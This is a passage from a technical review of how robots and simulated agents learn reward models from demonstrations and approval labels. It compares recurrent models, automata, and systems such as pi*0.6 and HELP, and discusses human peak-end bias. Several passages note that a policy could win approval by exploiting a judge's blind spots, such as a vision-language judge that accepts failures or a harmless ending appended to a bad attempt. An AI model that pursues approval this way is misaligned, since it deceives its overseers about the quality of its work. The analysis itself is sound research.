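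They then trained agents on the learned rewards, with the LSTM's hidden state as part of each agent's input. Agents trained with the skip-connection model did best. Their performance was closest to that of agents given the true reward and the true memory, and was better on Timer and Lunar Lander. On Lunar Lander, agents trained with any of the three LSTM models learned to land, but only those with the skip connection reliably learned to hover afterwards. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned memory was easier for the agents to use than the true step count.

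Training was less reliable on Lunar Lander, where about half of the models got stuck at a high error. The reported prediction errors cover only the best five of ten models for each design. The stuck models tended to predict negative rewards for some steps and offset them with excessive positive ones. The researchers knew that the true rewards were never negative, so they changed the network to discourage negative predictions, but this did not fully solve the problem.

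To simulate mistakes by a judge, they swapped return labels between trajectories. On nearly every measure, the skip-connection model did better than the memoryless model with correct labels until at least 30 percent of its own labels were swapped. They did not run this test on Lunar Lander.

### What a yes-or-no label would change

A program generated all the labels in these experiments, and each was an exact return, a form of feedback people rarely give. In the Key task, the return is the number of steps spent in the treasure zone with the key, so it can carry up to about 6.6 bits of information, while an approval label carries at most one.

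The label would still show that the key matters, because the person would say no to a visit to the treasure without it. The data are also favourable because half of the Key trajectories reach the treasure with the key, which would make yes and no equally common. In the Charger task, the return increases smoothly with the charge, but a label shows only whether the return passed the person's threshold. The learner would need many attempts close to that threshold to find out how much the charge matters.

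The training objective also has to change from squared error to the cross-entropy used for the logistic label model. The step rewards no longer have to add up to a known return, because the label depends only on the gap between their sum and an unknown threshold. If every attempt has 100 steps, we can add 0.01 to every step's reward and 1 to the threshold without changing any prediction. But on attempts of 200 steps, the changed model scores each one 1 point higher relative to the threshold than the original model would.

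The embedding-space design seems to suit approval labels better, because a verdict applies to the whole attempt, as an automaton's accepting state does. We could predict the chance of approval after each step and use the change in that prediction as the step's reward. But these rewards may also be poor, as the step rewards on Timer were, because training doesn't test the predictions made partway through an attempt.

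### Recurrent models trained on safety verdicts

Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, train a recurrent model on yes-or-no labels and deal with both problems. They assume that a violation can't be undone, so once an attempt becomes unacceptable it stays unacceptable. The model uses a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, and gives each step a factor p_t between 0 and 1. The predicted chance that the attempt is still acceptable is the product of the factors so far:

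$$P(\text{acceptable up to step } T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad c_t = -\ln p_t$$

If three steps have factors of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.10, the chance is their product, 9.5 percent, and the third step accounts for nearly all of the reduction. Taking negative logarithms turns the factors into costs c_t of 0.02, 0.03 and 2.30, which add up like ordinary rewards. The policy, which also takes the GRU's hidden state as input, maximises a separate known reward while keeping its average total cost below a limit.

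The researchers usually require 90 percent of attempts to be acceptable, which gives a limit of −ln 0.9, or 0.105, on the average cost. This limit is stricter than the 90 percent target. If 95 percent of a policy's attempts are certain to be acceptable and the rest have a 1 percent chance, the policy meets the target, but its average cost is 0.23, more than twice the limit.

Rule B fits the assumption, because putting the bowl down too early is a permanent mistake. "All three objects must be on the table" fits less well, because placing a missing fork can make an incomplete attempt acceptable, but the predicted chance can never rise. The model could represent such a requirement only as a failure at a deadline or at the end of the attempt.

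Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated movement tasks. A hidden rule counted unsafe steps, such as moving too fast, and rejected an attempt once the count passed 25. They mainly compared the method with a memoryless model that learns a threshold and a cost for each step.

| | TraCeS | Memoryless cost and threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an average count of 25 or less, full set of labels | 12 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
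| The same, with 1,000 labelled attempts | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

An average below 25 does not show that 90 percent of attempts would pass. On one task the average was 24.7, so many attempts may have exceeded 25. The rule only adds up unsafe steps, so the memoryless model could have represented it exactly. Its failures therefore came from training, possibly because costs and thresholds can shift together. Because the rule ignores order, the result does not show that the recurrent model can learn a rule that depends on order.

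The labels also carried more information than one verdict per attempt. In the longest tasks, the model received a label every 20 steps of a 1,000-step attempt. Violations are permanent, so the 50 labels can form only 51 patterns and carry at most 5.7 bits in total. The figure of 1,000 labelled attempts also excludes the labelled recordings used to train the model beforehand. With a single label at the end of each of 5,000 attempts, the average count exceeded 25 on two of four tasks and reached 51 on one of them.

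Wrong labels made the results moderately worse. With 1,000 labelled attempts, three of four tasks stayed within the limit when 10 percent of the labels were wrong, but only one did at 20 percent. Hopper, a one-legged hopping task, exceeded the limit at every label error rate tested, including 5 percent.

In a small test, a person watched a simulated two-legged runner and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. After 100 labelled attempts per run, the trained policies stayed upright 67 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the memoryless model's policies and 50 percent for those of an earlier method that is given the threshold. Each method had only three runs, and the results varied widely, so the ranking is uncertain.

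*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) comes closer to combining labels with demonstrations. The method starts with a few rejected recordings and a large unlabelled collection that mixes acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. It groups whole recordings into bags. If 30 percent of the unlabelled recordings are acceptable, a random bag of ten has a 97 percent chance of containing at least one of them. The method therefore learns a cost that is higher for bags of rejected recordings than for unlabelled bags. It then uses behavioural cloning, giving more weight to recordings with a low total cost.

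This cost depends only on the current state and action, so it can't capture the two-place rule.

### Which dependencies each family can learn

Automata and recurrent models can both represent all six kinds of dependency to some extent, but experiments have covered them unevenly.

| Kind of dependency | Automata | Recurrent models |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Few memory states; DISS learned to dry off before recharging | Learned in the Key task from exact returns |
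| Condition that must hold throughout | One "broken" state | Learned from human labels in the falling test |
| Clock time and deadlines | One memory state per tick | Learned in Timer and Moving from exact returns |
| Counts and repetitions | One memory state per count, up to a fixed maximum | Learned for steps on the pad and, from yes-or-no labels, for unsafe steps |
| Accumulated amounts | One memory state per increment | Learned in the Charger task from exact returns |
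| Early events that leave no visible trace | Few memory states, if an event records them | Learned in the Key task from exact returns |

The versions of DISS and *L\*LM* in these experiments merge repeated events, so two knocks in a row look like one. This makes the search easier but prevents them from learning most counts and durations. Recurrent models are better suited to remembering quantities, because one number in the hidden state can represent a charge level that an automaton would need 51 memory states to track.

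Learning automata takes far less data from people than training recurrent networks. DISS used one or two demonstrations and Baert and colleagues used nine, while the recurrent models needed from a hundred to several thousand labelled trajectories. The 18 labelled missions in the air-combat study were too few for recurrent networks. The automata methods compensate for having less data with other knowledge, such as predefined events, a planner or assumptions about sub-goals.

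### Checking and reusing what the model has learned

A teacher can read an automaton and correct it. If it contains a transition to "broken" when the fork goes down before the bowl, the teacher can see that the robot has mistaken a habit for a rule. Automata are also easy to combine. We can enforce two rules at once by running their automata side by side and accepting a behaviour only if both accept it, though the combined automaton can have as many memory states as the product of the two originals' state counts.

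Numerical rewards are less predictable than rules when the world changes. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* describes a reward learned with maximum-entropy IRL on a similar grid. It led the agent safely to a charger, but after one charging tile was removed, the best route under the same reward went through the lava. A rule that forbids lava would still reject that route.

Checking a recurrent model takes more work. Early and colleagues ran hand-made trajectories through the model and plotted how the two numbers in its hidden state changed. In the Key task, the plot had separate regions for having the key and not having it, but it also separated trajectories by the agent's horizontal position, which has no bearing on whether the agent has the key. The researchers could interpret the plots because they already knew what the model was supposed to remember. This would be much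 harder if the hidden state were larger and the model were learning a person's unknown standard.

### Attempts longer than the training data

Early and colleagues trained and tested on attempts of the same length, so their results do not show how the model behaves on longer ones. In the Timer task, the hidden state moved along a curve as time passed, and after step 100 it would enter a region the model was never trained on.

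The product in *TraCeS* has a more predictable weakness, which is that small errors at each step multiply. If the model gives every harmless step a factor of 0.999 instead of 1, the predicted chance of acceptability is 90 percent after 100 harmless steps but 37 percent after 1,000. A model trained only on short attempts could therefore become far too cautious on longer ones. Training on long attempts corrects such errors, and Low and colleagues trained on attempts of up to 1,000 steps.

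An automaton can classify an attempt of any length as a yes or a no, but it can be wrong. Under the two-place rule, the teacher says yes to fork–fork and knife–knife and no to the two mixed orders. The four-state automaton that describes the teacher's rule fits these labels, but so does one with two memory states that accepts any table where an even number of places are laid knife first. A learner that prefers small automata will choose the two-state one or its mirror image, which counts the places laid fork first.

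These automata label every table with two places as the teacher does, but each mislabels four of the eight possible tables with three places. The version that counts knives accepts fork–knife–knife and rejects knife–knife–knife. More labels on two-place tables cannot correct this, but one approval of knife–knife–knife rules that version out.

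## Robots and simulated agents trained on both signals

The methods described so far combine demonstrations and labels into one estimate of a rule or reward. Large neural systems usually use them for different purposes. Demonstrations train a policy that can at least attempt the task. People then judge its attempts, and these labels train a reward or value function that is used to improve the policy. None of the systems below computes a joint posterior, so how the two signals interact depends on how each system is trained.

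### Marks on single moments

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) trained agents in a simulated house. One player gives instructions, such as putting an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, and the other carries them out or answers questions. The agent first learned the second role by behavioural cloning from recordings of two people playing. People then gave the agent instructions, and raters watched recordings and marked moments where the player following instructions made progress (positive) or a mistake (negative). They made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 five-minute episodes, about 14 per episode.

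The obvious approach is to train a model to predict the marks. Abramson and colleagues instead treat each mark as a comparison between two moments in the same episode, which they call *inter-temporal Bradley–Terry modelling*. A network gives a utility U to everything that has happened up to a given time. For two times t₁ < t₂ with utilities U₁ and U₂, the loss is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -\ln \sigma(U_2 - U_1) & \text{if all marks between them are positive} \\ -\ln \sigma(U_1 - U_2) & \text{if all marks between them are negative} \\ C\,(U_2-U_1)^2 & \text{if there are no marks between them} \end{cases}$$

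where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and C is a constant. Pairs with marks of both signs between them do not count. The reward for a step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(x_{\le t+1}) - U(x_{\le t})$$

The loss uses only differences within an episode, so the learner does not have to estimate a threshold for approval, and people do not have to compare episodes with different rooms and instructions, which they find hard. The embedding-space LSTM of Early and colleagues also used changes in a prediction as rewards, but here the predictions are checked against the marks throughout the episode.

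However, the marks do not show how much each event is worth. Suppose the agent picks up the duck (positive), carries it into the wrong room (negative) and then puts it on the right shelf (positive). The loss pushes the utility up, down and up again, but it does not compare the start with the end, because marks of both signs lie between them. With these three marks alone, the finished task could have a lower utility than the untouched duck. The model has to learn the relative sizes from other episodes.

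Demonstrations also help train the reward model. It starts from the weights of the cloned agent and is trained to predict the actions of human players as well as fit the marks. Abramson and colleagues found that this improved the reward model. The extra task helps the network pick out the parts of the scene that matter for acting, which the utility can then draw on, but it does not train the model to give human play a high utility. The researchers also made artificial failures by replacing an episode's instruction with one from another episode, so that good behaviour became wrong for the new instruction.

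For reinforcement learning, the researchers replayed the recorded instructions in the same simulated rooms and let the agent act freely, while it continued to learn from human play. This set-up can't teach the agent to ask clarifying questions, because a recording can't answer them.

The marks led to a large improvement over cloning alone. On a test of placing one object next to another, the cloned agent stopped improving after about 700,000 updates, and adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled its success rate. In live sessions with people, the final agent succeeded 89 percent of the time, which was 92 to 93 percent of the rate for human players. Other comparisons help to explain the result:

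- **A larger cloned agent** with more than twice as many parameters still did worse.
- **Rewards written by programmers** for six test tasks produced agents that did well on those tasks but struggled with people's own instructions.
- **A reward model that predicted the marks directly** did better than cloning but significantly worse than the comparison model.
- **A second round of play and marking**, on building towers, produced an agent that scored above human players on that task.

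Every agent started from human play and continued to learn from it, so these comparisons show what marks add to demonstrations but not how well an agent would learn from marks alone.

### Guessing when success happened

Marking moments takes more work than labelling whole recordings. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) tested how well a reward model could be learned from labels on whole recordings. A simulated robot arm had to put an object in a box, insert one object into another, slide an object or stack a banana. Each task had about 8,000 recordings, half of them available for learning the reward. Of these, between 181 and 371 were labelled as successes, depending on the task. The rest were an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, so the learner had no labelled examples of failure.

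Their method assigns an estimated reward to every step. Steps in a successful recording get 0 up to some time t₀ and 1 afterwards, while all steps in an unlabelled recording get 0. A classifier then learns to predict these estimates from the robot's state. Many of the estimates are wrong, because some unlabelled recordings are successful. To correct them, the method splits the recordings into two halves, trains a classifier on each half and uses it to relabel the other. Repeating this improves the estimates, and the split keeps a classifier from simply reproducing its own errors.

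The robot then learned a policy from the recordings and the predicted rewards. Behavioural cloning from the successful recordings reached only a third to two thirds of the score reached with the true rewards. The new method was consistently among the best and in several cases came close to that score. It had an advantage over cloning because it could also use good behaviour in the thousands of unlabelled recordings.

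Konyushkova and colleagues also tried labelling every step, and found that 16 to 47 recordings labelled this way were enough for similar results. They conclude that a few hundred successful demonstrations can replace step labels, but that step labels help when there are only 20 to 50. However, they used step labels on another 59 to 101 recordings per task to choose t₀ and other settings, so even the method meant to avoid step labels relied on some.

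The effect of errors in the reward depends on how the robot uses it. The main policy-learning method, which copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those it estimates to be good, worked even with quite inaccurate rewards. Another method, which does not stay close to recorded actions in this way, failed completely with a learned reward. Recorded behaviour can therefore protect a policy from a poor reward model, even if it does not improve the reward model itself.

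### From one label per attempt to a label for every action

In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) applied success labels to much larger robot models at the company Physical Intelligence. Their system is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. It first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. For each new task, people gave further demonstrations, then the robot made its own attempts. People labelled each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert took control to correct a mistake.

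The label determines the reward. If T is the last step, then

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t=T \text{ and the attempt succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t=T \text{ and the attempt failed} \\ -1 & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

where C_fail is a large constant. With 100 steps left in a successful attempt, the remaining return is −100. The penalty of 1 per step does not come from the person's label. It adds an assumption that faster is better, and C_fail sets the exchange rate between speed and failure. A careful policy that always succeeds in 600 steps has a return of about −600. A hasty one that takes 300 steps and fails one time in ten has a return of about −300 − 0.1 × C_fail, so it scores higher unless C_fail is above 3,000.

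A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict the remaining return from the current observation. In a promising situation, this is roughly minus the number of steps until success. The value function first trains on demonstrations and then on the robot's attempts as well, including failures. Its predictions are the system's answer to the credit assignment problem. The *advantage* of an action compares the prediction before it with what happened over the next 50 steps:

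$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+49} r_k + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts that a shirt will take another 300 steps. If it predicts 220 more after the robot has taken 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 220 + 300 = 30, so the robot has saved 30 steps. If the shirt slips and the prediction after those 50 steps is 340 instead, the advantage is −90.

Amin and colleagues then reduce the advantage to one bit that records whether it is above a threshold. They usually set the threshold so that about 40 percent of the data from the robot's attempts counts as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already did reliably but slowly, they allowed only 10 percent. During training, the policy receives the bit as extra text, "positive" or "negative", and learns which actions go with each. After training, the text is always "positive", so the policy can learn from bad actions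 without adopting them. The system thus turns a person's single verdict on an attempt into a label for each short stretch of movement, but these labels come from the value function, which can be wrong.

Human corrections and the demonstrations at the start of training on each task count as positive, whatever the value function predicts. Shah and colleagues made much the same assumption when they treated every demonstration as acceptable. The rest of a corrected attempt can also go into the training data. If a rescued attempt counts as a success, the value function may learn that a cup about to fall usually ends up safely on the table, which is true only if a person steps in.

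The next table compares the final robots with the same model after demonstrations only. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

| Task | Attempts collected | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds, no corrections | Throughput rose by 50% |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 450 without corrections, 287 with | Throughput more than doubled, and failures fell by about half |
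| Double espresso | 414 without corrections, 429 with | Throughput more than doubled, and failures fell by about half |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 without corrections and 360 with, in each of two rounds | Throughput fell at first, then reached twice the starting level |

The final success rate was above 90 percent on every task except varied laundry. The robots also ran for long periods outside these tests, including 13 hours of making espresso. How the labels were used to train the policy mattered a great deal. When Amin and colleagues trained policies on the same data with two standard reinforcement learning methods, throughput on the T-shirt task was far lower than with their own method.

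Another experiment tested whether labels can remove one particular fault. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt that started flat on the table, in a position where the earlier policy often failed. An attempt succeeded only if the collar ended up centred and facing up within 200 seconds. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time.

In the main text, Amin and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning alone, with no corrections or new demonstrations. But their appendix lists about 1,000 attempts without corrections and 658 with them for the same experiment. If the appendix is right, experts may have shown the robot how to get the collar right, so the improvement may not be due to the labels alone. The T-shirt and shorts task is clearer evidence that labels can improve a policy without corrections, although the gain there was mostly in speed.

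### Can the reward do without demonstrations?

In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that demonstrations are a poor basis for a reward. Many reward models for robots learn to estimate task progress from demonstrations, on the assumption that progress only increases. A robot in training drops things and loses progress, so such a model has to score behaviour unlike anything in its demonstrations.

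Their reward model, eVTA₀, learns only from a robot's own attempts and their outcomes. It estimates the probability that the attempt will succeed, given what has happened so far. If S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and H_t is the history up to step t, then

$$p_t = P(S=1 \mid H_t), \qquad p_t = \mathbb{E}[\,p_{t+1} \mid H_t\,]$$

The second equation holds because we can't expect our own estimate to change in a particular direction. Suppose a robot has gripped a bowl and has a 60 percent chance of success. If the next step raises that chance to 80 percent half the time, it must lower the chance to 40 percent the other half.

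To train the model, we use the person's or simulator's label as the target at the last step. At every earlier step, the target is the model's own prediction at the next step, taken from a slowly updated copy of the model, so the label spreads backwards through the attempt. We could instead use the final label as the target for every step. The average target would be the same, but if a robot did everything right until it failed in the last second, every step would get a target of 0.

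The two kinds of target differed as the theory suggests. On demonstrations, where predictions should rise over time, the correlation between the prediction and the order of the frames was 0.84 with the step-by-step targets and 0.37 with the final label. Both versions separated successes from failures well, and the final-label version was slightly more accurate at the end of the attempt.

The reward for a step is p_t − 1. Without the subtraction, every extra step would earn something, and the robot could gain by taking longer. Wu and colleagues compared this reward with three others on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. All four started from the same policy and used the same algorithm and 6,400 attempts. On the group of long tasks, the success rate changed as follows:

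| Reward | Change in success rate |
|---|---|
| eVTA₀ | +10.8 points |
| The reward formula from *π\*0.6* | +2.2 points |
| The success label alone | −1.4 points |
| Robometer, a model that learns mainly from demonstrations | −13.8 points |

The second row tests only the reward formula from *π\*0.6*, without the value function, the "positive" label or the human corrections, so it does not show that *π\*0.6* as a whole is worse. eVTA₀ also had an advantage over the plain success label because it had already learned from 1,600 labelled attempts. Its training used slightly more information than yes-or-no labels, since failed attempts that resembled successful ones received a target above 0.

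Robometer's poor result challenges the use of both signals in the reward. Although it had learned from 400 demonstrations of these tasks and 452 artificial failures, it still misdirected the policy. Outcome labels on the robot's own attempts were better evidence of what the reward should be.

The robots still needed demonstrations. The starting policy for LIBERO had learned from 40 of them, one per task, and Wu and colleagues chose it because it succeeded at least sometimes on every task. The attempts that trained eVTA₀ also came from a policy that had learned from demonstrations. If a robot never succeeds, every label is a no, the estimated chance of success is 0 everywhere, and the reward is the same whatever the robot does. Demonstrations solve this problem of getting a first approval by providing a policy that sometimes succeeds. The policy can also carry over the teacher's habits. A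 robot that learned to put the fork down last may keep doing so when the order doesn't affect the reward.

The probability of success also depends on the policy. If a robot is holding a bowl by its rim, an unskilled policy may be almost certain to fail where a skilled one would succeed easily. Wu and colleagues therefore update the reward model as the policy improves. They tested this on a real robot arm with two tasks, picking up a carrot from a moving conveyor and placing one shuttlecock on another. The policies started from 20 and 60 demonstrations, and each task used 100 labelled attempts in two rounds of 50.

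| Policy | Carrot | Shuttlecock |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 32 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Reward model trained once on all 100 attempts | 36 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| Reward model updated after each round | 42 of 50 | 43 of 50 |

The labels clearly helped, but the advantage of updating the reward model is less certain, since a difference of four or six successes in 50 trials could be chance. In one test with the shuttlecock in a new position, the robot went from no successes in 10 trials to 7. It had learned from successful attempts in other positions, so labels can extend a skill beyond what the demonstrations covered once the robot has some successes to learn from.

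### Keeping only the useful parts

Labelling a whole attempt a success also approves the mistakes in it. If a robot drops a test tube twice, picks it up and finishes the task, imitating the whole attempt teaches it to drop test tubes. To avoid this, *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the robot's attempts into pieces, and a model called VLAC-CUT sorts them into progress, recovery from a mistake, idling and behaviour that leads to failure. The policy then imitates only the progress and recovery pieces.

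The idea resembles Cui and Niekum's critiques, in which a person divided a trajectory into good and bad segments. Here a model divides the trajectory, and Zhai and colleagues leave out the bad segments. They did not find a reliable way to use these segments as negative examples with their training method. *π\*0.6* keeps such segments and marks them as negative.

People still provide demonstrations and corrections. Two people supervise twelve robots. One watches the robots, resets the scene and decides when a robot needs help, and the other takes control remotely. Each training round mixes the original demonstrations, the corrections and the selected segments in roughly equal parts. The tests covered four laboratory tasks, such as putting a beaker in a refrigerator. The table compares the last round with and without the selected segments.

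| Task | Demonstrations only | Last round, corrections but no segments | Last round, corrections and segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaker into refrigerator | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Plate into microplate reader | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Four test tubes into a rack | 35% | 70% | 95% |
| Beaker onto magnetic stirrer | 55% | 70% | 90% |

Within each round, both versions started from the same policy and used the same corrections. The first three tasks had already been through one round with segments, so the middle column does not show what corrections alone would achieve from the beginning. The version with segments did better in all seven comparisons across the two rounds, and its gain in success rate was on average 2.2 times as large. But it also had more data, so showing that the cutting itself helps would require a comparison with the same attempts left whole.

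The robots' completion times provide some evidence. After training on the demonstrations, successful attempts at the refrigerator task took 72 seconds. They took 85 seconds after the first round and 67 after the second. Zhai and colleagues explain that the robot first learned to recover from its mistakes, which takes time, and then to make fewer of them.

The savings in human work also depend on earlier labelling. To build and test VLAC-CUT, annotators gave graded ratings of progress at 375,172 points in robot videos, rather than a yes or no on each attempt, and used negative values for situations worse than the start.

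### When a model gives the verdict

People judged success in *π\*0.6*, and labelling thousands of attempts is tedious. A vision-language model could do it instead, but it might approve attempts that failed. Zhai and colleagues tested how well several models recognise the outcome in 3,515 recordings. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best overall accuracy, 86.7 percent, when given the frames in their original order. VLAC-CUT reached 84.3 percent.

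Most of the recordings ended in success, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model judges failures. Zhai and colleagues also report a separate score for each outcome, from which we can estimate how often each model made each kind of mistake.

| Judge | Accuracy | Failures it accepted | Successes it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.7% | about 72% | under 2% |
| VLAC-CUT | 84.3% | about 30% | about 13% |

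Gemini, the more accurate model, therefore accepted most of the failures. Only 17 or 18 percent of the recordings were failures, which limited how much these mistakes lowered its accuracy. A robot in training fails more often. If it succeeds half the time and the error rates stay the same, about 42 percent of the attempts that Gemini accepts will be failures, compared with about a quarter of those that VLAC-CUT accepts.

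Such mistakes are worse than random noise, because a judge that accepts a box that only looks closed will accept it every time, and the robot gets no training signal to close it properly. Having people check a sample of the accepted attempts would reveal the problem. Checking rejected attempts would be less useful, because Gemini rarely rejects a success.

### What these systems remember

The systems differ in how much of the past their reward model or critic can use.

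| System | What the reward model or critic can use |
|---|---|
| Abramson and colleagues | The episode so far, through an LSTM |
| Konyushkova and colleagues | The current state only |
| Amin and colleagues | The current camera images and joint positions, with the instruction |
| Wu and colleagues | Five recent observations, two steps apart |
| Zhai and colleagues | The trajectory in which a state appears |

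Amin and colleagues assume that the current observation is a Markovian state, meaning that it contains everything relevant about the past. They note that this is a common simplification in robotics but is not true in general. The assumption does no harm in the collar experiment, because the camera shows which way the collar faces, but it would make the two-place rule impossible to learn.

Some of the rules in their own tests depend on the past. An espresso attempt fails if the robot drops the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee. If the robot drops it, picks it up and carries on, the predicted value will probably fall at the drop and rise again once the portafilter is back in the gripper, even though the attempt has already failed. This is because the scene looks as it did before and the value function has no record of the drop. One bit of memory for whether the portafilter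 has been dropped would be enough to fix this.

The time limits raise the same problem. A half-folded shirt looks the same after 60 seconds as after 190, but with a 200-second limit the robot is likely to succeed only in the first case. The value function doesn't take elapsed time as an input, so it averages over the two cases. The penalty for each step partly makes up for this by encouraging speed throughout. In the box task, most of the remaining failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

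The critic in HELP scores a state in the context of its trajectory, so it can give identical scenes different scores, but the policy it helps to train still chooses actions from the current state. In the refrigerator task, dropping the beaker counts as a failure even if the robot picks it up again. HELP keeps recovery segments, so it may train the policy to pick up dropped beakers even though doing so can't turn the failed attempt into a success.

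An LSTM can in principle keep a record of a drop for the rest of the episode. But Abramson and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.96, so a reward 100 steps away counted for less than 2 percent of an immediate one. Even if the reward model records an early mistake, a penalty that comes much later does little to train the agent to avoid it.

More history does not always improve a model's predictions. In theory, the success probability that Wu and colleagues estimate depends on the whole history, but their model uses a window of only nine steps. Increasing the input from one observation to five improved its predictions, but with longer windows it became worse at detecting when the robot was moving away from success and at telling successes from failures. Wu and colleagues suggest that it gave too much weight to earlier progress. In their tasks, the recent past was usually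 enough to predict the outcome, so the labels did little to train the model to recognize which older events mattered.

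## What the judge does not see, remember or wait for

A reward model can learn a dependency only if it affects people's verdicts. Suppose the espresso robot drops the portafilter early in the video, and the person watching has forgotten this by the end. The label will be a yes, even if the reward model has a perfect record of the drop. The same happens if the camera missed the drop, or if the damage shows up only the next morning.

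### Peaks and endings

A person who labels a whole trajectory has to turn a series of moments into one verdict, largely from memory. Much of the psychological research on this concerns pain. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 students hold one hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in the water for the same 60 seconds plus another 30, during which the water warmed by about one degree but stayed unpleasant. Asked which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. About half of the students knew that it had lasted longer, but this had little to do with their choice.

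The usual explanation is the *peak-end rule*: people's overall judgement of an experience is close to an average of its most intense moment and its last one, and duration counts for little. The results fit this rule, since 17 of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell during the extra 30 seconds chose the longer trial, compared with only five of the 11 who felt little or no improvement.

People who give approval labels judge someone else's behaviour, so studies of observers are the most relevant. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study in which people read a series of discomfort ratings, supposedly given by another person every five minutes. The highest and the last rating together explained 94 percent of the variation in people's overall judgements, and duration explained only another 3 percent. People judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. In another study, doctors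 and nurses rated the discomfort patients had felt during colonoscopies that lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. Their ratings depended mainly on the worst and the final moments and were unrelated to duration.

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end score and people's overall judgements. Duration had almost no effect, but the plain average of all the moments predicted the judgements about as well as the peak-end score did. The average can also explain the odd preference for 2, 5, 8, 4 over 2, 5, 8, because adding the 4 lowers it from 5 to 4.75. The evidence that people neglect duration is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give special weight to endings.

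The rule also has limits. According to *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, peaks and endings become weaker predictors of judgements somewhere between three and seven weeks later. When people judge whole days, they largely ignore how the day ended. None of these studies asked for a yes-or-no verdict on a machine's work, so we don't know how large the effect is for approval labels.

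### How the rule changes a verdict

Suppose a robot serves dinner, and a guest rates each of its faults from 0 to 10. It brushes a sleeve (2), splashes soup on the tablecloth (5) and spills wine on someone's lap (8). In a second attempt, it repeats these three faults in the same order and then knocks over the salt (4). The guest follows the peak-end rule and approves of any attempt that scores below 7.

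| Attempt | Faults in order | Total | Average of worst and last | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 8 | No |
| Second | 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 6 | Yes |

A Markovian reward can fit both labels only if it gives a positive reward for knocking over the salt, and a robot maximising it would then do so whenever it could. A recurrent model can fit the labels more sensibly by storing two numbers, the worst fault so far and the latest one. But this extra memory makes the model reproduce the guest's rule exactly, including the guest's forgetting, so the robot could still win approval by adding a harmless ending to a dinner with a serious spill.

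### Whether to copy or correct the judge

Whether the model should copy the peak-end rule depends on what the reward is for. If the aim is for people to come back, what they remember matters. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which doctors held the colonoscope still for a short time before removing it at the end of the procedure. Patients found the whole procedure less unpleasant, and more of them returned for another. But Armitage argues that prolonging pain without fully informing patients fails to respect their autonomy.

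If the reward should measure harm or the quality of the work, the model should correct for the rule. Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice of the longer trial a mistake, and doubt that anyone who made it would have kept a hand in the water if offered a towel after 60 seconds. This suggests that demonstrations could help, because a demonstrator chooses as the task unfolds and does not have to rely on a memory of the whole. But nobody tested the towel offer, and a demonstration of a faultless dinner would not show how much worse a spill is than some scattered salt.

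The labels alone can't show whether a correction is needed. A person may give the ending extra weight because of how memory works, or because the ending is what matters, as when a cake comes out burnt. Marks made while watching help to distinguish these explanations. In the cold-water experiment, the students reported their discomfort continuously, and at 60 seconds the average was 8.4 in one trial and 8.3 in the other. Adding up these reports would have favoured the shorter trial. The marks that DeepMind's raters placed on single moments could also help, though someone still has to decide how to combine them, such as by adding up the faults or rejecting any attempt with a spill.

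A narrower question might also help. Back (2025) reports that peak and end effects in people's judgements of their own well-being depended on how general the question was. "Did the robot spill anything?" may therefore get a more reliable answer than "Was that acceptable?" Asking more people the general question would help less, because patients, doctors and nurses all showed the same pattern.

### When the judge sees only part of the attempt

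Suppose a teacher requires the plate to be placed before the bowl but judges the table-setting robot from a photograph of the finished table. All six orders look the same, so the teacher approves them all. After one demonstration of plate, bowl, fork, the robot tries fork, plate, bowl and then bowl, plate, fork, and gets a yes for both. If it assumes that the teacher saw everything and that one label in ten is wrong, the probability it gives rule A (any order) rises from 11 to 77 percent, and the probability of the correct rule B falls to 17 percent. The demonstration showed the plate being placed first, but that does not prevent this error when every label comes from a teacher who cannot see the order.

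The robot can avoid this error if it knows what the teacher saw. The two approvals then fit all three rules equally well, so the probabilities do not change. This is a reason to record what each judge had in view.

### How often verdicts on computer tasks are wrong

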